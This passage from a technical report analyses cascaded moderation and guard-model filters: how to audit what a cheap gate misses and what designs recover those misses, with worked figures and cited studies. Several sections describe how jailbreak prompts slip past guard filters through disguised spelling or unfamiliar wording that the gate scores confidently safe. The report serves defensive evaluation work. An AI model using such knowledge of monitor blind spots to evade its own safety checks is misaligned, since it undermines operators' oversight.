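| Reviewers marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 300,000 |
| Nobody reviewed | 4,000,000 | 80,000 |

An elusion test would put recall at 76%, by comparing the 250,000 documents marked relevant with the 80,000 relevant ones that nobody reviewed. Sampling all three groups (documents marked relevant, documents rejected and documents never reviewed) gives 37% (225,000 of 605,000), because it includes the 300,000 relevant documents that reviewers had wrongly rejected.

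Real reviews have shown gaps almost as large. ACEDS cites a 2024 comparison in which elusion tests estimated recall at 94% and 91%, while wider samples estimated it at 65% and 55%. In a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, the figures were 100% and 64%. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the ACEDS article, advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. But courts in cases about Uber and insulin prices have also found elusion tests insufficient on their own and required samples from all three groups.

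Moderators can check the later stages by reviewing far fewer messages than they would need to check the gate. Suppose the stages behind the gate in the earlier example act on 6,000 of the 8,000 harmful messages they receive and dismiss the other 2,000. The dismissed group then contains 194,000 messages, one in 97 of them harmful. A sample of 10,000 from this group would contain about 103 misses, compared with two in a sample of the same size from what the gate passed. An operator who audits both groups equally will learn far more about the later stages' misses than about the gate's, even if the gate misses just as many harmful messages.

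### Sampling where misses are more likely

An audit can find more misses if it concentrates on messages that scored just below the gate's threshold. Suppose half of the 2,000 misses are among the 200,000 highest-scoring passed messages, and reviewers read 5,000 messages from that group and 5,000 from the rest.

| Gate's score | Messages passed | Misses | Misses expected in 5,000 reviews | Misses that each find represents |
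|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 200,000 | 1,000 | 25 | 40 |
| Lower | 9,600,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1,920 |

The operator multiplies each miss found by the number in the last column, so the estimate is right on average. Reviewers now find about 25 misses instead of two, which gives them many more examples to learn from and a good estimate for the group near the threshold. But the estimate for the whole gate is still poor. If reviewers find 25 misses near the threshold and none in the lower group, as they will more than half the time, the estimated recall is 89%. It drops to 73% if they find one miss in the lower group, and to 62% if they find two.

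Sampling by score works well only if the score predicts where the misses are. When a gate confidently passes attacks, as ModernBERT did with many path traversal attacks, auditors who sample by its score are less likely to find them. Sampling by a different model's score may help.

*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses this kind of weighting in a filter for low-quality content. People review what the filter escalates and audit some of what it passes. The system records each item's probability of being selected for the audit, and an audited item that had a 1% chance counts as 100 items in the estimated miss rate. The estimate covers only items that simpler models earlier in the process could not settle, so it leaves out anything those models wrongly passed.

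Gao and colleagues also found that uneven checking can damage the next version of a filter. In one test, they retrained the model on examples it was known to have got wrong. When the new model passed the lowest-scoring half of the items, it missed 72% of the low-quality ones, compared with 16% after retraining on a representative random sample.

### Using the strong model as an auditor

An operator could make a large audit practical by running the strong model on a random sample of passed messages and having people read only the ones it flags. In the example, the strong model already examines 200,000 flagged messages a day, or 6 million in 30 days. A sample of 490,000 passed messages would add about 8% to its work for the month. Suppose it catches 90% of the harmful messages in the sample and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. People would read about 2,540 messages instead of 490,000,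 and about 90 of the 2,540 would be real misses.

This audit is itself a serial cascade, because people read only what the strong model flags, so any harm it misses is never counted. Those misses don't matter for some decisions, such as judging how much a better gate would help. For that, an operator needs to count only the passed messages that the later stages would have acted on, and the strong model's flags give a direct estimate of that number.

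The comparison can mislead if people judge the flagged messages and the model alone judges the passed ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look more accurate than it is. Dobi and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing their language model with the majority vote of three people before using it for a new policy. They then send a random share of its daily work to human reviewers. The model cut labelling costs by more than 90%.

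### What prevalence figures measure

Large platforms often publish prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content, instead of recall. They estimate it by sampling from all views, whether or not a filter had flagged the content. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review commissioned by Google, explains how YouTube did this. YouTube divided views into five groups, four based on the score a classifier gave the video and one for videos without a score. Reviewers judged about 4,000 views a day, drawn disproportionately from the risky groups. YouTube adjusted each group's sample size daily, based on violation rates over the previous 90 days.

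In Barnett's simulation of this method, where 0.2% of views were violations, a single day's estimate had a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points, or half the true value. Averaging the daily estimates over three months reduces the margin to about 0.01 points.

Pinterest's current method gives every item its own chance of selection, based on its number of views and a risk score from the company's safety models. A small constant in the formula lets even items with very low scores enter the sample. In three policy areas, adding the risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. But relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, raising the score to the fourth power made the confidence interval almost three times as wide as using the score unchanged. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can detect a change of about 5 to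 6.5% in prevalence from one week to the next.

An operator can't calculate a filter's recall from prevalence. Suppose a filter removes 900 of 1,000 violating videos before anyone watches them, and the other 100 get ten views each. If one of those 100 then gets 100,000 views, violating views rise about a hundredfold, but the filter's recall is still 90%. Prevalence can also fall because fewer people post violations, and Google's *Transparency Report* says that YouTube's rate will rise if the company adds a new kind of violation to its rules. Prevalence is a poor measure of harm for a private message such as the one about the bus, because a threat that frightens one person counts as a single view.

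### Reports, appeals and planted cases

User reports can reveal missed cases, such as the abbreviated insults at DoorDash, but they give only a minimum count. Dobi and colleagues point out that people don't report many harms and may not report violating content they were looking for. At Pinterest, prevalence correlates only weakly with the number of reports that reviewers confirm.

Two other common statistics, the proactive rate and appeal figures, don't measure what a system missed. Facebook (2019) defined its "proactive rate" as the share of the content it acted on that it found before anyone reported it. If a platform acted on 8,000 posts and found 7,600 of them itself, the rate is 95%, whether it missed 2,000 other posts or 200,000. Facebook's appeal figures likewise cover only content it had already acted on, so they can reveal wrongful removals but not harmful posts that stayed up.

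An operator can also plant harmful messages in the traffic and count how many the gate flags. If it flags 380 out of 400, its recall on those messages is 95%, with an uncertainty range of about 92% to 97%. This test needs far fewer messages than a random audit because the operator already knows which ones are harmful. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes how Pinterest has specialists label reference items and uses those labels as known answers to check the quality of moderation decisions.

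The result applies only to the kinds of harm someone thought to plant. If the 400 messages are all plain threats, a gate that misses every veiled one could still score 95%. Deliberately difficult cases instead overstate how much the gate misses. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports tests built around cases that its models had handled poorly, and cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Planted cases are better for detecting when a gate gets worse at catching something it used to catch, or for measuring how much harm the auditors overlook.

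### When the auditor misses the same things

An audit counts only the harm that the auditor recognises. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 daily misses use a new code word that the gate doesn't detect and the reviewers don't understand. Even if the reviewers read all 9.8 million passed messages, they would count 1,500 misses and estimate a recall of 84% instead of 80%. The same error occurs if the auditor is a language model that misses the same kinds of harm as the gate, and Yang's results suggest that choosing a model from another company may not help much.

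Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, argue that an estimate of recall is valid only if people judge the sample independently of the process under test. In lawsuits, the same decisions often train the software, determine when the review stops and then serve as the standard for checking it. Cormack and colleagues instead build blinded judgments into the review. A moderation team could similarly mix passed and flagged messages in one queue, so that reviewers don't know which ones the gate cleared and aren't inclined to agree with it.

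Hiding the gate's verdict from reviewers keeps it from influencing them, but it does not give them information they lack. A reviewer who reads the bus message without its context may pass it for the same reason the gate did.

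## Which designs lose less, and what do they cost?

Operators have several ways to reduce the amount of harmful content that a gate misses. Each addresses a different kind of miss, and each adds computation, delay or false alarms. The simplest is to lower the gate's threshold, which needs no new software.

### Lowering the gate's threshold

The hypothetical gate catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, in a million messages of which 10,000 are harmful. If the scores of harmful and harmless messages follow two bell curves of equal width, those two rates determine how many of each the gate would flag at any other threshold.

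| Gate's recall | Harmless messages flagged | Messages forwarded | Extra strong-model calls per extra harmful message forwarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 58,500 | |
| 95% | 10% | 108,500 | 100 |
| 99% | 27% | 281,000 | 430 |
| 99.9% | 57% | 569,000 | 3,200 |

Raising the first filter's recall from 90% to 95% nearly doubles the strong model's work. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% doubles the work again but catches only 90 more harmful messages.

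Real gates can be worse. Huang and colleagues also tried to find web overlays with hand-written rules that search a page's code. The strictest set of rules found two-thirds of the overlays, and two looser sets found 97 to 98%. Judging by each set's precision, the strictest flagged about 36% of all pages and the looser ones roughly 78 to 87%, so a gate using the looser rules would save very little work.

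Lowering the gate's threshold recovers the harmful items that scored just below the old one. Recovering those that scored close to zero requires a threshold so low that the gate forwards almost everything.

### Escalating the uncertain cases

A gate with an uncertainty band decides items with high or low scores itself and escalates those in between. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this design in GuardChain, a filter for jailbreak prompts. Pattern-matching rules run first. LightGBM then scores the remaining prompts from 0 to 1, mainly by how often certain words and character sequences occur. With the standard band, GuardChain blocks prompts that score above 0.65, allows those below 0.35 and sends the rest to Mamba-130M, a small neural language model that runs on a graphics processor.

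| Test prompts | F1 with a band of 0.45–0.55 | F1 with a band of 0.35–0.65 | Change in average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same sources as the training data | 0.911 | 0.912 | 32 to 33 ms |
| The same, with disguised spelling | 0.943 | 0.941 | 38 to 40 ms |
| From sources absent from the training data | 0.478 | 0.573 | 39 to 43 ms |

The wider band helped only with prompts from new sources. On those prompts, the rules and LightGBM alone let through 2,307 of 3,196 attacks. The wider band sent a fifth of the prompts to Mamba, which caught 397 of the missed attacks, but 1,910 (60% of all attacks) still got through. Mamba alone would have missed about 2.5%.

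Most of the lost attacks had low scores, so they never entered the band. LightGBM gives almost no weight to words missing from its training data, so an attack in unfamiliar words looks much like a prompt with no sign of attack. Majhi and colleagues call this "confident miscalibration". The band relies on the gate's own score to identify the gate's mistakes, which fails when the gate is confidently wrong.

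Running Mamba on everything would have wrongly flagged more harmless prompts. In this test, it flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts, compared with 7 for the pipeline.

A much wider band recovers more. Majhi and colleagues ran a separate test on disguised prompts, with a support vector machine as the gate. As they widened the band in steps from 0.45–0.55 to 0.15–0.85, the share of prompts escalated rose from 6% to 55%, and F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.82. These scores don't match the paper's main results on disguised prompts, so only the trend is informative.

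They also trained a small model to choose which prompts to escalate. On familiar prompts, it did slightly better than a fixed band while escalating only 1.1% of them. On disguised prompts, it escalated 0.4% and did worse than the fixed band, because it had learned to rely on LightGBM from data where LightGBM was reliable.

Extra stages can also introduce errors. On familiar prompts, LightGBM had an F1 of 0.968 alone and 0.909 with the pattern-matching rules in front of it. The rules decided about 18% of the prompts, probably including some that LightGBM would have judged correctly.

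### A trigger that bypasses the gate

To catch confident misses, an operator needs a route to the next stage that doesn't depend on the gate's score. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) describes one in an image filter for child safety. An image classifier and an object detector screen every image in about 12 milliseconds. An image goes to the second stage if they flag it as unsafe or ambiguous, or if it contains any text. The second stage extracts the text and passes it to a language model, along with the names of the detected objects. The visual filter might classify a beach photograph with a sexual invitation written across it as harmless, but the image would still go to the second stage because it contains text.

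The team tested the system on 1,054 images, 683 of them sexual content that a filter should block. In 44 of the images, safety depended mainly on the text. The full system caught all 25 unsafe images in that group and wrongly flagged 8 of the 19 safe ones. With so few unsafe images, its true recall could be as low as 86%.

Across all 1,054 images, the second stage raised the number of unsafe images caught from 608 to only 610. It cut false alarms from 133 to 123 and added about 108 milliseconds. Panchal and colleagues don't report how the visual filter did alone on the images with text, so the trigger's own effect is unknown. Either the visual filter had already caught nearly all of the 25, or the second stage dismissed about as many unsafe images as it added. The developers ran this evaluation themselves, on a proprietary system.

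A trigger has to check every item, including those the gate would pass. The paper lists text extraction under the second stage, so the 12 milliseconds probably don't include the search for text. About a quarter of the test images contained text alongside other visual content, and each needs the slower analysis.

For the bus message, a useful trigger would be a report from the recipient or a record that the recipient had blocked the sender before. Such triggers use information that was unavailable to the gate. They also add little work if they are rare. A condition that 0.5% of messages meet adds at most 5,000 strong-model calls per million messages.

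### Separate thresholds for each kind of harm

A score of 0.4 often means different things for different kinds of harm, so a single threshold often won't suit them all. In tests by Majhi and colleagues, LightGBM had its best F1 with a threshold of 0.15 for toxic comments, 0.18 for personal data and 0.45 for hate speech. An uncertainty band has to move with the threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, a margin of 0.15 on either side covers every score from 0 to 0.30, so the gate also escalates most of the harmless comments.

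Son, Baek and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization*, published an early method for choosing such thresholds together. Separate scores indicate whether a post contains, say, a child, a weapon or physical violence. A written rule combines them, for example "a child, and either a weapon or violence". The method then looks for the thresholds with the highest recall at a required precision, by minimising

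loss = −recall + α × max(required precision − precision, 0)

Here α is a large number, so the penalty for falling short of the required precision outweighs any gain in recall. A tiny change in a threshold usually changes no verdicts, so an optimiser that works in small steps can't tell which way to move it. Son and colleagues therefore replaced the sharp cut-off with a smooth curve when calculating each step, so that posts near a threshold influence whether it moves up or down. The search takes a few seconds, and no model needs retraining.

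On nine kinds of Korean hate speech, with a required precision of 90%, the tuned thresholds had a recall of 94.4%, compared with 90.7% when the threshold was 0.5 for every kind. At a required precision of 95%, the tuned thresholds had a recall of 85.1%, slightly below the 86.9% of a model trained specifically for the policy, and the 0.5 threshold didn't reach the required precision. Son and colleagues didn't compare their method with the best single threshold, so separate thresholds may help less than these figures suggest. On data from the social app Azar, their method had 6.5% higher recall than thresholds set by moderation experts, at a precision of 98.5%.

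The method was also used to clear harmless posts automatically, as a gate does. At a required precision of 97.5%, it could clear at most 14% of the harmless posts, and up to one in 40 of the posts it cleared would still be hateful. An operator tuning a gate would do better to set a maximum miss rate for each kind of harm than a required precision, because precision depends heavily on how common harm is.

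Setting a separate threshold for each harm can raise recall on a neglected one without loosening the filter for the rest, but false alarms add up. If nine categories each wrongly flag 1% of harmless posts, independently of one another, together they flag 8.6%. Rare harms may also have too few examples to set a threshold.

### One model that gives the verdict and the category

In a single-pass design, one model gives both the verdict and the category, so nothing is lost in a handover between stages. Meta's Llama Guard is an early example. It writes "safe" or "unsafe" first and adds the category only if the content is unsafe. *RealGuard* (2026) measured an average of about three tokens and 29 milliseconds per answer for Llama Guard 3.

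The order of the output matters because a language model can't revise what it has already written. The model described in *ThinkGuard* (2025) gives its verdict, then the category and then a critique, so the critique can only explain a wrong verdict, not correct it. Other guard models write out their reasoning before the verdict, which is meant to make the verdict more accurate.

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same small Llama model twice on the same data, once with written reasoning before the verdict and once without. The average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. Na also had an existing reasoning guard regenerate its reasoning several times, and the majority verdict differed from the original on only 5% of inputs. A guard without reasoning, built on a 395-million-parameter relative of BERT, scored 82.90 with about a hundredth of the computation.

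*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found something similar in a guard for text and images. New reasoning changed 2.5% of its verdicts on text, and its overall advantage over a guard without reasoning came from image-only tests. But *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), which also held the base model and training data constant, found that reasoning improved results, especially on harder test sets. Its reasoning examples came from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, while Na's came from a different collection, which may explain part of the disagreement. Reasoning's effect on average accuracy therefore seems to depend on the training and the test.

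The evidence is more consistent for filters that are allowed very few false alarms. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to judge safety and ran it with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved its accuracy, but when the model could flag at most 1% of harmless items, its recall was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without.

Reasoning pushes the model's scores towards 0 or 1, even when the model is wrong. In one example, the model gave a harmless prompt a 9% probability of being unsafe before it reasoned and 99% afterwards. Raising the threshold enough to remove such a false alarm would also remove many correct detections. Chegini and colleagues found that combining the scores produced with and without reasoning kept most of the benefits of each, although the operator then has to run both modes.

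This problem matters most at the last stage of a cascade, where operators are most likely to use reasoning and where false alarms affect users. False alarms matter less at the first filter, but reasoning is usually too slow to use there.

There is less evidence on whether the category should come before the verdict. Wang and colleagues compared four ways of questioning TikTok's video model. F1 was 59.9 when they asked only whether to act on the video. It rose slightly, to 61.3, when they also asked about the specific violation as a separate question, and to 60.8 when they added a definition of the violation before the two separate questions. It fell slightly, to 58.5, when they linked the two questions in sequence, using the category as a step towards the verdict.

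A system can also use category predictions to flag items that its safety verdict missed. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes rules under which a predicted harm category or jailbreak technique changes a "safe" verdict to "unsafe", but never the reverse. Such rules can't lower recall, but they can add false alarms. The category prediction may also miss the same items as the verdict, because both come from the same model.

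Operators who need a score should check where in the output the verdict appears. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) points out that the guard model WildGuard doesn't put its verdict in the first token, so a score read from there is almost meaningless.

A single-pass model removes the handovers between stages, but it still misses some violations and has to run on every item. It isn't always more accurate, as the separate models in the experiment by Ren and colleagues showed. It also can't make policy decisions that depend on facts outside the text, such as whether the recipient reported the bus message.

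### Different filters on all the traffic

If two filters have different weaknesses, letting either one block an item can catch even items that the other confidently passed. Yang's pairing of rules with a language model was an example, and the tests by Majhi and colleagues show how much two filters can differ. On disguised prompts, LightGBM caught 94% of attacks and Gemma-2B, a Google language model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task, caught 56%. On prompts from new sources, LightGBM caught 26% and Gemma 67%. Used together this way, they would catch at least 94% of the disguised attacks and 67% of those from new sources, because the pair blocks everything that either filter blocks alone.

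Running both filters on every request costs about $16 per million requests here, compared with $13.50 for Gemma alone. It also raises more false alarms. On disguised prompts, the reported precision and recall imply that LightGBM flagged about 5% of harmless prompts and Gemma about 7%, so the pair would flag between 7% and 12%.

Filters of different types still share some errors. Majhi and colleagues write that their support vector machine and Mamba fail on "disjoint inputs" because only 23% of their errors overlap. But each was wrong on about 4% of the 5,924 familiar prompts, so if their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 10 prompts. A 23% overlap means roughly 50 to 90 shared errors, depending on how the percentage was calculated. The two filters complement each other, but multiplying their error rates would greatly overstate how well they do so.

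An operator can save money by using the different filters only to decide which items to forward to the strong model. Several cheap filters examine every item, and any one of them can forward it, so some harmful items that one filter misses still reach the strong model. The strong model then removes many of the extra false alarms. A support vector machine is cheap enough to be one of these filters, at about $0.17 per million requests.

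### Escalating a random share

An operator can also send a small random share of passed messages to the strong model, but this catches very little extra harm per call. In the invented traffic, sampling 1% of the 941,500 passed messages adds 9,415 calls and includes about 10 of the 1,000 harmful messages that the gate missed. Assuming the bell curves from earlier, lowering the threshold until the gate forwards 9,415 more messages would include about 140 harmful ones.

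The benefit is information. The sample doubles as a random audit and as training data that the gate did not select.

In a system like TikTok's, sampling 0.1% of the videos the gate discards would add 97,500 language model calls per 100 million uploads, increasing the model's work by 4%. If one in a thousand discarded videos broke the rules, the sample would contain about 98 violations. If the model or a reviewer recognised them, that would be enough to estimate the gate's losses to within about 20%.

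Hiding earlier verdicts from the people who label the sample matters here too. Huang and colleagues had 289 web pages labelled twice, once with a model's answer filled in and once without. The two labels differed on 12 pages, and on 11 of those the label given with the answer filled in matched the model's answer.

### When staging remains the better choice

A gate is worth having if it costs far less than the next stage and ranks harmful items well above harmless ones. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) illustrates the second condition with general decision tasks. On one task, the first model was right 60% of the time and the second 73%. The cascade matched the second model only by escalating 95% of cases, so it avoided just 5% of the calls to that model. On another task, the first model was right 86% of the time and the second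 91%. The cascade reached 93% while escalating a quarter of cases. Its gain in accuracy over the second model could be chance, but it avoided three quarters of the calls to that model. The study measured accuracy rather than recall on rare harms, which requires a gate to rank items even better.

Staging is also the better choice when the next step is human review, because no platform can have people read everything. The same is true when the next step needs information that the operator can't collect for every item, such as account history. A second stage is also valuable where false alarms cause serious problems, as in Anthropic's auto mode.

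The case for a gate weakens as strong models get cheaper. Huang and colleagues trained a smaller image model to detect overlays by imitating Gemini 2.5 Flash. The smaller model costs $63 per million pages, and Gemini costs $381. On 592 pages labelled without any model's help, the smaller model's F1 was 87.9 and Gemini's was 84.4, though the difference could be due to chance. An operator who can replace a strong model with one that costs a sixth as much may no longer need a gate that discards items for good.

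### Three designs on the same traffic

Suppose again that a service receives a million messages, 10,000 of them harmful. Of the harmful messages, 8,000 are plain abuse, 1,000 are veiled threats and 1,000 use code words. The operator has a gate, a strong model and a list of known code words that costs almost nothing to run. The table shows the share of each kind of message that the gate, the model and the list each flag.

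| Messages | Gate, usual threshold | Gate, lower threshold | Word list | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain abuse | 97.5% | 99.5% | 30% | 98% |
| Veiled threats | 60% | 85% | 10% | 80% |
| Code words | 60% | 65% | 90% | 80% |
| Harmless | 5% | 15% | 2% | 2% |

The lower threshold helps much more with veiled threats than with code words, because the gate gives very low harm scores to most of the coded messages it misses. For simplicity, we assume that the filters err independently on messages of the same kind, and that in every design the strong model wrongly flags 2% of the harmless messages it receives.

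With the usual threshold, the gate forwards 7,800 plain, 600 veiled and 600 coded messages. The system then catches

7,800 × 0.98 + 600 × 0.80 + 600 × 0.80 = 8,604

or 86% of the harmful messages. The other designs follow in the same way. Costs count 1 unit for each message the gate reads and 100 for each strong-model call.

| Design | Recall | False alarms | Strong-model calls | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
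| Gate with the usual threshold | 86.0% | 990 | 58,500 | 6.9 million |
| Gate with the lower threshold | 90.0% | 2,970 | 157,960 | 16.8 million |
| Gate or word list can forward | 89.8% | 1,366 | 77,770 | 8.8 million |

The lower threshold and the word list raise recall by almost the same amount, but the lower threshold requires about 250 extra strong-model calls for each additional harmful message caught, compared with about 50 for the word list. Running the strong model on everything would raise recall to 94.4% and require 100 million units.

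The word list does this well only because it contains 90% of the code words in use. If senders switched to new ones and the list caught only 10% of coded messages, recall would fall to 87.3% with almost as many strong-model calls. The lower threshold would then catch more harm than the word list.
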